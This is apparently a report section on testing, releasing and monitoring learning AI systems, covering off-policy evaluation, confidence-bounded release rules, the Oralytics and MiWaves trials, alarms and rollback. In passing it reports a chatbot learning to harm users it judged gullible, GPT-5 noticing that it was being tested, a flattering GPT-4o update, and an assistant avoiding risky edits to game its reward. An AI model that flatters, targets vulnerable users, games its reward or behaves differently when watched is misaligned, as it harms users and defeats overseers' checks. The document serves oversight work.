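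The simulated users have to differ in ways the model can notice, because a chatbot can learn to harm only the users it recognises as gullible, as one did in Williams and colleagues' study. An operator can send the model the same request from several profiles, such as a confident user, a lonely user who talks to the chatbot every night, and a user with a history of addiction. If the advice gets worse for one of them, someone should read those conversations. Lambert points out that memory makes this hard, because the operator would need profiles covering all the normal ways people use the product.

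A simulated user who announces a crisis in the first message is an easy test, so subtle signs of trouble need particular attention. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The six models Mpathic tested generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases. Its separate test on eating disorders included warning signs that users presented as dieting, discipline or fitness.

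Simulations are only as realistic as the evidence behind them. *The chatbot delusion crisis* describes how Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT turned 18 publicly reported cases into more than 2,000 simulated scenarios. Pataranutaporn calls this a first step in the absence of better data. The scenarios can help explore what might have happened in those cases, but they all come from 18 people whose stories were serious enough to become public. They leave out people who came to milder harm or never told anyone.

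Real transcripts avoid some of this because a person wrote the user's side, but that person was replying to another model. When a new model continues the conversation, the test can show whether it would make things worse from there, but not whether it would have let things go that far.

A model may also behave better because it recognises the test. In 14% of samples in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness that its alignment was being tested, so the evaluators could not rule out that it behaves worse elsewhere. This is one reason to build test conversations from real ones, including their typing errors and changes of subject, and to be wary when a simulation finds no problems. When a simulation does find a problem, as OpenAI's did in August 2026, the operator should assume the problem is real until a sufficiently large test with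 real users shows otherwise.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

An operator may already have records of real people in the situations that matter. Off-policy evaluation uses such records, gathered under an old policy, to estimate how a new policy would perform. It relies on the old policy having sometimes done, by chance, what the new one would do more often.

The standard method is importance weighting. Each record contains a situation s, the action a that the agent took, and the reward r that followed. For n records:

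estimated reward = (1/n) · Σ [ π_new(a | s) ÷ π_old(a | s) ] · r

Each record's weight is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy would. If a reminder app's old policy sent a prompt with probability 0.2 and the new one would send it with probability 0.8, each case with a prompt gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each case without one gets a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25.

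Suppose the app has 1,000 records of this kind:

| | Cases | Followed by a walk | Weight | Weighted walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sent | 200 | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| No prompt | 800 | 160 | 0.25 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | | 280 |

People went for a walk in 22% of cases under the old policy, and the estimate for the new one is 28%. The team gets this estimate without sending anyone an extra prompt.

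The method becomes unstable when the old policy rarely took the action. If it had sent prompts with a probability of 0.01, the 1,000 records would contain about ten prompts, each with a weight of 80. One more walk among those ten people would raise the estimate by eight percentage points. The effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², where w is each record's weight, is a standard measure of how much information the weighted records contain. The 1,000 records contain about as much information as 308 equally weighted records in the first example and 16 in the second.

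If the old policy never took an action, its data contain no examples of that action to weight. The limits of 0.1 and 0.8 in HeartSteps help because they keep the weight on any prompt to at most 8.

Operators can steady an estimate by capping the weights, say at 10. If rewards are never negative, capping can only lower the estimate, which is cautious when estimating a benefit but can understate a harm. If the new policy would often take a rarely tried action that hurts people, the capped estimate leaves out part of the harm, so the operator should also report the harm estimate without a cap.

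Sequences of decisions are harder to evaluate because their weights multiply. Ten decisions with a weight of 4 each have a combined weight of over a million. To estimate whether users will tire of the new policy over several weeks, the team would have to combine hundreds of decisions, and almost all the evidence would come from a handful of people whose records happened to match the new policy's choices. Even a single chatbot reply has this problem, because each word is a decision. If the new version is 5% more likely to produce each word of a 100-word reply, that reply has a weight of about 130. Off-policy evaluation therefore suits individual choices, such as whether to send a prompt or show a code suggestion, much better than whole conversations.

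It also inherits any fault in the reward. If OpenAI had been able to estimate thumbs-up ratings this way in April 2025, the result would presumably have agreed with its A/B test. The team should also use the same records to estimate a measure of harm, such as how often people turned off notifications.

### A release rule that requires evidence

The estimate of 28% could still be luck. Philip Thomas and colleagues developed methods for high-confidence policy improvement, which accept a new policy only if the data support it at a chosen level of confidence. In *Science* in 2019, they extended the idea to what they call Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The procedure has four steps:

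1. The designer defines the unwanted behaviour as something measurable, and sets the largest acceptable chance of wrongly approving it, such as 5%.
2. The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a new policy.
3. It uses the rest of the data, which played no part in that choice, to calculate a pessimistic estimate of the policy's performance.
4. If the pessimistic estimate is not good enough, it returns no new policy and the old one stays in use.

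For a score based on many independent cases, a common approximation for the third step is:

95% lower bound = estimate − 1.645 × standard error

The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary between samples. Suppose the current policy scores 0.60 and the new one 0.62. With a standard error of 0.02, the lower bound on the new policy's score is 0.587, which is below 0.60, so the update fails. If the standard error were 0.01, the bound would be 0.604 and the update would pass. When an update fails this way, the team has to collect more data or keep the old policy. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many cases.

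The comparison assumes that the team knows the current score exactly. If that score also has a standard error of 0.01, the difference of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.014 and a lower bound of −0.003, so the update no longer passes.

The Seldonian rule requires evidence that an update hasn't lowered the score, whereas a search for significant regressions blocks an update only if there is evidence that it has. Small tests have large standard errors, so they let almost every update through when the operator blocks only significant falls, but almost none under the Seldonian rule. This gives a company that wants to release quickly a much better incentive, because it has a reason to run larger tests, though the rule can also delay useful changes. For an update that only fixes bugs, the operator might accept a lower bound slightly below the old score, as long as the comparison is with the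 first release and the losses cannot accumulate.

Frequent updates weaken the guarantee. If a team tests 20 new versions that are no better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the total risk at 5%, the team could limit each version's risk to 0.25%. It would then subtract about 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.645, and the update that had just passed with a bound of 0.604 would fail with 0.592. Reusing the same test cases weakens the guarantee further, because the team gradually learns what passes, so an agent that updates every few hours needs a steady supply of new ones.

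The operator should apply the same rule to each serious harm separately, requiring the upper bound on that harm's rate to stay below a limit. Otherwise a large gain in approval can offset an increase in bad advice.

### A small release, and the people it misses

An update that has passed these tests can go to a small share of users first. The first stage might last two weeks and include 1% of users, chosen at random so that the team can compare them with the rest. OpenAI planned to offer an optional early version to users who want to give direct feedback, but people who sign up for one are probably more confident and better informed than most. A team that relies only on these volunteers may never see how the update affects the users it could hurt most.

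OpenAI had tried the April 2025 update on a small number of users before releasing it widely. The test failed because it measured whether those users liked the model. During a small release, the team should also have people read conversations, follow up on the results of advice, and look at groups of users separately.

An average can hide harm to a group. If an update raises satisfaction by one point among 98% of users and lowers it by 20 points among the other 2%, the average still rises by 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 points, and the release looks like a success.

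Finding no harm in a test is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as expanded in September, acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. If a harm occurs in a fraction r of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n random conversations is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so a test that finds no harm shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n.

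With no harmful case in 30,000 random conversations, the overall rate is below about 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. But a group that makes up 2% of users accounts for only about 600 of those conversations, so its limit is 3/600, or 0.5%.

| Random conversations, none harmful | Highest plausible overall rate | Conversations from a 2% group | Highest plausible rate in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 30 | About 10% |
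| 30,000 | 0.01% | 600 | 0.5% |
| 1,500,000 | 0.0002% | 30,000 | 0.01% |

In April 2025, 2% of ChatGPT's users was ten million people. If each of them had one conversation a week and 0.5% of those conversations were harmful, there would be 50,000 harmful conversations a week. The test with 30,000 clean results could not rule out that rate.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful case. If they miss half, the limit for the group doubles to 1%. If the 600 conversations come from only 40 people, they contain less information than 600 independent ones, and the limit should be higher still.

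Some important groups are far smaller than 2%. Bentley et al. (2026) cite an OpenAI figure of roughly 1.2 million weekly users who indicate a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so this group is about 0.15% of the total. In an online test with 100,000 users, about 150 would be in this group in a given week, and only 75 of them would have the new version. OpenAI gave no sample size for the online test that outweighed its bad self-harm result in August 2026. Unless the test was very large or focused on these users, it could easily have missed a real increase.

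An operator that needs 30,000 conversations from one group can avoid collecting 1.5 million at random by sampling separately from people who seem likely to belong to the group. It can then weight the results to estimate the overall rate. This requires software that sorts conversations by sensitive traits, so the company needs strict limits on who can see the labels and how long it keeps them. The software will miss people who give no sign of belonging to the group.

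Even a well-designed small release can reveal only the harms that appear while it lasts. Two weeks is long enough to find bad advice about medication but probably too short to find growing dependence on a chatbot, so some measurement has to continue after everyone has the update.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer who has to approve an update may have no time to repeat the tests. Asking for the following material would reveal most of the weaknesses described above:

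| Ask for | Reason to hold the release |
|---|---|
| Every part of the reward, its weight, and what has changed since the last version | Nobody has listed how the agent could increase each part by bad means |
| Results for the exact version that users will get | The team tested the changes only one at a time |
| The date of each behavioural test and the judge that scored it | The team wrote the tests after training, or trained the model on the same judge's scores |
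| The worst conversations with each type of simulated user | The team can supply only average scores |
| The largest weights and the effective sample size behind any off-policy estimate | A few records determine the result |
| The confidence bound, and how many earlier versions failed the same test | The team kept trying until one passed |
| The number of cases from each vulnerable group | The group is too small to rule out a rate of harm that the operator would refuse to accept |
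| Testers' objections, in their own words, and the name of whoever overruled them | There are objections but no answer to them |

A team should investigate a tester's vague objection before dismissing it. The reviewer can ask the tester for ten conversations in which the model felt wrong, and the team can run the same openings on the old version. Other testers then read both versions without knowing which is which. If they pick the new one as the stranger of the two in 15 of 20 comparisons, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The team can then look for what those conversations have in common, write a test for it, and add it to the tests that every later update has to pass.

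## Watching the running system and reversing harm

Some harms appear only after a small release has ended, and others come from faults that testing the agent would not find, such as a crashed server. Health trials are useful for studying monitoring because researchers have to plan it in advance and some publish what went wrong.

The main example is Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days. Twice a day, an hour before they usually brushed, an RL algorithm decided whether to send a prompt to their phone, for a total of 140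 decisions per person.

### How Oralytics decides whether to send a prompt

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm whose reward is brushing quality, measured in seconds, minus a penalty for burden. A prompt incurs the penalty when the person already brushes well and has had many prompts recently, with a further penalty once recent prompts pass another limit. The algorithm uses the time of day, the past week's brushing and prompts, and whether the person opened the app the day before to estimate how much reward a prompt would add. It updates its estimates every Sunday using all participants' data together.

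The probability of sending is the average of ρ(x) over the plausible values of x, where

ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / (1 + c·e^(−bx))^k

L_min and L_max are the lowest and highest permitted probabilities, and b, c and k set the shape of the curve between them. With limits of 0.2 and 0.8 and b, c and k all set to 1, a prompt with no effect (x = 0) has a probability of 0.5, while x = 3 gives 0.77 and x = −3 gives 0.23.

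HeartSteps uses a sharper rule, which sets the chance of sending a prompt to the probability that the prompt does more good than harm. When a prompt makes almost no difference, that chance can differ greatly between two runs of the same trial, because one run may estimate x at 0.1 and the other at −0.1, both with little uncertainty. The smooth curve gives chances of 0.51 and 0.49, so a repeat of the trial would treat people much as the first one did.

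Limiting the probability of sending a prompt lets researchers check the algorithm afterwards. Suppose it decides 1,000 times whether to send someone a prompt that evening. If the probability is 0.8, about 200 of those evenings pass without a prompt, and the team can compare them with the other 800. If it is 0.99, only about ten do, and the estimated effect of a prompt becomes four times as uncertain. If it is 1, the team has no evenings without a prompt to use for comparison. *reBandit* (2024) gives this reason for keeping the probability between 0.2 and 0.8 in MiWaves, an app for young adults who want to use less cannabis.

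The limits also have a drawback, since a MiWaves user whom prompts never help still gets one at a fifth of decisions. *Power Constrained Bandits* (2020) found in simulations that algorithms with such limits approach the best policy the limits allow about as fast as unrestricted ones approach the best policy overall. The lasting loss is therefore the difference in performance between those two policies. That loss is acceptable for a toothbrushing message, but if an action turns out to hurt people, its minimum probability has to become 0.

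### Fallback policies

A fallback policy is a simple, tested behaviour to which the system returns when something fails. Oralytics had three fallbacks:

- Each morning, the system sent the phone a schedule for the rest of the person's 70 days. If the phone could not get a new one, it used the last one it had saved.
- If the system could not build a schedule, it chose each prompt at random with a probability of 0.5.
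- If a record was faulty or late, the system stored it but did not learn from it.

The saved schedule used current information for the first day. For the rest of the first two weeks, it assumed that the person's brushing stayed the same and that they had not opened the app. After that, it was random.

If the MiWaves algorithm failed, a central program called the backend controller sent prompts with a probability of 0.5 instead of following a saved schedule. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the pilot study, the controller and the algorithm ran on the same machine, and both crashed when it ran short of memory. A fallback can't help in such a crash if it shares a machine with the program it replaces.

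Random prompts suit a trial because they keep the data useful, but they can be wrong for the user. If the app is sending too many prompts, switching to a prompt probability of 0.5 could make the problem worse for anyone whose probability was lower. A released reminder app should probably fall back to very few prompts, but an app that reminds people to take heart medication should fall back to a fixed daily reminder.

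### Red, yellow and green alarms

In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (2026), Trella, Ghosh and colleagues grade faults by severity. A red fault, such as an unreasonable number of prompts, harms people's experience or ruins data, and someone must fix it immediately. A yellow fault stops the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, but a fallback protects people in the meantime. A green fault only needs a written record so that later analysis can account for it.

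In both the Oralytics and MiWaves trials, the software emailed the developers when it detected a fault. Oralytics staff also checked a dashboard every day that included the number of prompts scheduled for each person. The Oralytics team had little time before launch and wrote broad checks, such as one alarm for any failure to reach the controller, then spent longer finding the cause of each alarm. The MiWaves team wrote more specific checks and fixed faults faster.

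| Fault | People affected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Oralytics: algorithm unavailable, two days in November 2023 and two in January 2024 | 23, then 24 | Phones used their saved schedules, and the team restarted the system |
| Oralytics: failure to read the database, on three days | 1, 1 and 5 | Random prompts |
| Oralytics: data on app use missing, on eight days | 1 each day | The system left the records out of learning |
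| Oralytics: blank schedules, because the controller did not wait for all of them | Most had no prompts scheduled | Fixed the next business day |
| Oralytics: data saved wrongly | 7 of 79 | The team excluded all seven from its analysis |
| MiWaves: too little memory, twice | Not given | More memory and a new alarm, which went off once more |
| MiWaves: algorithm not told that staff had removed fraudulent participants | One person got the decision meant for another | Fixed within a day |
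| MiWaves: wrong time of day in decisions | Not given | Corrected during the trial, under a new version number |

In one failure, the system exceeded a limit on requests per minute as more people joined, and it received empty replies instead of data on app use.

The checks for too many prompts and for probabilities outside the limits found no problems in either trial. Almost all the failures were in the connections between programs. Trella and colleagues rightly conclude that the alarms and fallbacks were worth building, but they grade some faults too leniently. They graded the blank schedules green because the algorithm itself was working, even though the schedules left people without prompts. Operators should grade a fault by its effect on people, regardless of which team has to fix it.

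The framework covers technical failures, such as malformed data, while deliberately leaving out cases where an algorithm runs without errors but learns the wrong thing.

### What the trials found

*Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, the registration for Oralytics, lists the trial's main question as whether sending a prompt improves brushing. Trella and colleagues left that question to a separate analysis and asked whether the algorithm had learned anything.

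For each of 16 situations, the researchers simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation, then checked whether the real algorithm's estimates stood out from the simulated ones. The algorithm had learned that prompts help in the evening for people who brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app. It had also learned that they do not help in the morning for people who already brushed well and used the app. The estimates also rose during the trial for poor brushers in the morning who had received more prompts, but the simulations produced similar rises by chance, so a team that watched only those estimates would have reported a success that the evidence did not support.

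The researchers also used simulations to test whether learning from everyone's data together had helped. It raised average brushing time slightly, to 69.7 seconds from 69.4 with a separate algorithm for each person. At the lower quartile, among the people who brushed worst and had most to gain, the figure was 43.0 seconds either way.

The MiWaves trial followed in spring 2024, with 122 people taking part for 30 days each. Like Oralytics, it gave everyone the learning algorithm, so neither trial can show how people would have done without it. A larger Oralytics trial should help, because everyone gets the toothbrush and an app that records brushing, but only one group gets coaching. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists 230 participants, a start in January 2026 and completion in September 2027. Veeva's *personalized digital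 coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial* lists brushing habits over 19 weeks as the main outcome. A good result would support the coaching as a whole, but it wouldn't show that learning beats prompts sent at random.

Liu and colleagues are preparing their learning trial with an earlier ADAPT study that uses no learning algorithm. For about three months, the study sends activity suggestions to people in cardiac rehabilitation with a fixed probability of 0.5. The team uses the data to build its simulator and set the learning algorithm's starting estimates.

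### What to watch in any live learner

An operator who also wants to catch an agent that is learning the wrong thing has to watch more than the software:

| Measure | Reminder app | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Weekly walking | Bugs traced to accepted edits |
| Behaviour rates | Prompts per person per day | Share of requests that end in an edit, a question or a refusal |
| Complaints | Prompts switched off, app deleted | Edits undone, support requests |
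| Differences between groups | Age, phone, wristband | Programming language, experience |
| Data faults | Missing, late or impossible records | Sessions with no recorded result |
| Measures kept out of the reward | Pain or annoyance, from a monthly question | Expert review of randomly chosen edits |

A change in how often an agent does something is often the first sign of a problem. Cursor discovered that Composer was avoiding risky edits after seeing its editing rate fall. Data faults can have ordinary causes. *SigmaScheduling* (2025), which reuses the Oralytics data, had to drop three people whose records were corrupted. They had entered usual brushing times between midnight and 4 a.m., which a question at sign-up would have caught. The Oralytics toothbrush also had no storage, so some brushing sessions never reached the researchers. If a system recorded these gaps as "did not brush", the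 algorithm would learn that its prompts had failed.

The last row matters most, because a system cannot be checked with the same measure that its training optimises. MiWaves rewarded its algorithm for people's engagement with the app and its prompts, but its purpose was to reduce cannabis use. If the algorithm learned to send prompts when people were bored and likely to open them, engagement would rise whether or not anyone used less cannabis. Reported cannabis use is a better check, though it misses people who stop reporting.

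Choosing between updates by their scores on a measure optimises the agent for that measure, just as training on it does. Operators should therefore keep at least one measure out of both training and version selection, and use it only to raise alarms.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

A team that tests every day for a rise in complaints has the same problem as one that tests many versions before release. Over 20 independent days at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. After a few false alarms, people stop reading them. Here too, dividing the 5% by 20 keeps the total risk down, but the stricter test delays real alarms. If a fault shifts each day's result by 1.5 standard errors, the 5% test catches it on 44% of days and the stricter one on about 10%, so the average wait for an alarm rises from 2.3 days to more than ten.

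Dividing also requires the team to know how many checks it will make, and a released app has no last day. Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoid this by carrying evidence forward. Suppose 2% of users normally complain and the team wants to detect a rise to 4%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it for each user:

- after a complaint, multiply by 0.04 / 0.02 = 2
- after no complaint, multiply by 0.96 / 0.98 ≈ 0.98

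If the true rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96 / 0.98) = 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So the team can check the score after every user, for as long as it likes, and raise an alarm if the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

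The score reaches 20 after roughly 400 users if the true rate is 4%, but takes roughly 4,000 if the rate is 3%, because the test is designed to detect a larger rise. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays every real one.

A long healthy period causes another delay, because after 1,000 users at the normal rate the score has typically fallen to about 0.002 and has to climb back. A CUSUM chart, a tool from factory quality control, prevents this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1. The chart will eventually give a false alarm, so the team has to decide how often it can tolerate one and use past data to set the threshold.

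All these calculations assume that each complaint is separate evidence, so ten complaints from one angry user should not count as ten. They also assume that the normal rate stays at 2%. If people complain more every winter, the score will rise even if the agent has no fault. Keeping a small, randomly chosen group on the fallback policy gives the team a baseline and is also the best way to notice harm that builds up over months.

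### How to stop and go back

The person on duty should be able to stop the agent's learning at any hour, without anyone else's approval or proof that anything is wrong. Restarting it should take more people, who in the reminder app's change plan would be the research lead and the clinician. Some events, such as a probability outside its limits, should stop the learning automatically. In a clinical trial, the team has to write these rules into the protocol beforehand, because improvised changes make the results hard to interpret.

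1. **Stop updates and keep the evidence.** Stopping updates leaves the latest policy running, so if that policy is the problem, people are still exposed to it.
2. **Switch affected users to the fallback policy.** The team should have rehearsed this, including on a day when the main server is down.
3. **Restore the last good checkpoint.** It has to include the code, settings and stored notes as well as the model. An old model with last week's bad notes can repeat last week's behaviour.
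4. **Trace the cause.** The log should hold the inputs the agent used for each decision, the probability, the random seed and the software version.
5. **Remove the bad data or memories and learn again without them.** The team should move them to a separate store, since investigators may need them.
6. **Tell the people affected** what happened, when, what they should check and how to get help.

Researchers can't trace an agent's decision if the log holds corrected data instead of the data the agent used. In one HeartSteps deployment, step counts sometimes arrived late, so the algorithm worked with estimates. The real counts later overwrote those estimates, and researchers could no longer reconstruct some of the algorithm's decisions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend storing both. They also describe a good test of a log, used in Oralytics and MiWaves. Researchers recalculated the algorithm's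 settings after every update from the stored data and checked that they matched the originals.

How hard it is to remove bad data's influence depends on the agent. The Oralytics algorithm recalculates its estimates from the whole history each week, so deleting a bad record removes its direct influence at the next update. With a large language model, the team has to return to a checkpoint from before the bad data and train again. In either case, the agent may have acted on what it learned from the bad data in the meantime, and people's reactions to those actions would also be in the data. The team should therefore review everything recorded since the first bad update, even if individual records look normal.

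A rollback does not undo harm already done. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o within about a day, but anyone who had quit a job or stopped a medicine on the flattering version's advice still had to live with the consequences. A rollback also cannot recall sent messages, spent money or leaked secrets. The company should tell users which advice to reconsider, not just that it has "fixed an issue", and should contact those in most danger directly.

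### One fault in the reminder app

Suppose the reminder app has 4,000 users, 1,000 on each of four wristband models. On Monday, one manufacturer updates its software, and its wristband starts counting the arm movement of picking up a phone as 40 steps. Ghosh and colleagues warn that makers of commercial devices can change how their devices count steps without telling developers.

People pick up their phones when a prompt arrives, so prompts now seem to produce steps. The reward is the logarithm of the step count, so the error is largest for people who are sitting still. An extra 40 steps adds 2.2 to the reward when the count starts at 5, but only 0.04 when it starts at 1,000. So each night, the app learns to send more prompts to people who don't get up.

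The app has a "No more today" button, which 2% of users normally press on any day. Every evening, the team checks 200 users of each wristband, choosing different people each day, and updates the score from the previous example. It restarts the score at 1 every Monday. The thresholds are:

- **Yellow:** the score reaches 20, or prompts per person in one group exceed last week's average by more than 50%. Someone investigates within a day.
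- **Red:** the score reaches 400, or both yellow alarms occur in the same group. Learning stops before the next nightly update.

With four groups and 52 weeks, the score could raise a false alarm 208 times a year. That means at most about ten false alarms a year at the yellow threshold, and at most about one every two years at 400.

| Day | Average probability of sending | Prompts per person | Presses among 200 users | Score |
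|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.30 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Tuesday | 0.38 | 1.9 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Wednesday | 0.46 | 2.3 | 9 | 14 |
| Thursday | 0.55 | 2.75 | 9 | 137 |

On Wednesday evening, prompts are 53% above last week's average of 1.5, which sets off a yellow alarm. The engineer who investigates on Thursday sees that recorded steps have risen too, but the phones' own step counters, which the reward doesn't use, show no increase. From the recorded steps alone, the engineer could easily conclude that the app has found better moments to send prompts. That evening the score passes 20. Two yellow alarms in one group make a red one, so the engineer on duty turns off learning for the 1,000 users and lowers their probability of getting a prompt to 0.1.

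On Friday, the log shows that every suspect record carries the wristband's new software version. The team sets aside all 20,000 records from Monday to Thursday and recalculates the estimates without them. The result matches the checkpoint from Sunday night, so the team restores it. But it keeps the current dosage, the running total of recent prompts, because people did receive the extra prompts. Their average dosage is now about 8 instead of 6, and resetting it to 6 would make the app underestimate how tired of prompts they are. The team also marks the records so that they never enter the starting estimates for new users.

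The message to users could read: "From Monday to Thursday, a wristband update made our app overestimate how much its prompts helped you, so you may have received too many. We have gone back to last Sunday's settings and are sending very few prompts while we fix this. Your step counts for those days may be too high. If you walked more than was comfortable because of the prompts, please contact our nurse."

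The team could avoid the false steps by ignoring the first two minutes after each decision, but that would change the reward, and the change plan requires a simulation, a small trial and ethics board approval for that. The team instead waits for the manufacturer's correction, which arrives 12 days later. Staff then wear the corrected band next to an older one and check that picking up a phone adds no steps.

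The research lead and the clinician then let the app learn again for half of the group. They check 100 of these users a day until the score falls below 1/20. A score of 1/20 is as strong evidence against a 4% rate as a score of 20 is for it. If the rate is normal, this takes about 470 users, or five days. If prompts per person also stay within the usual range, they let the app learn again for the other half.

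By then, the app has sent about 2,450 extra prompts, and some users have deleted it. Those users are missing from every later average, so the group will look healthier than it is unless the team counts them separately.
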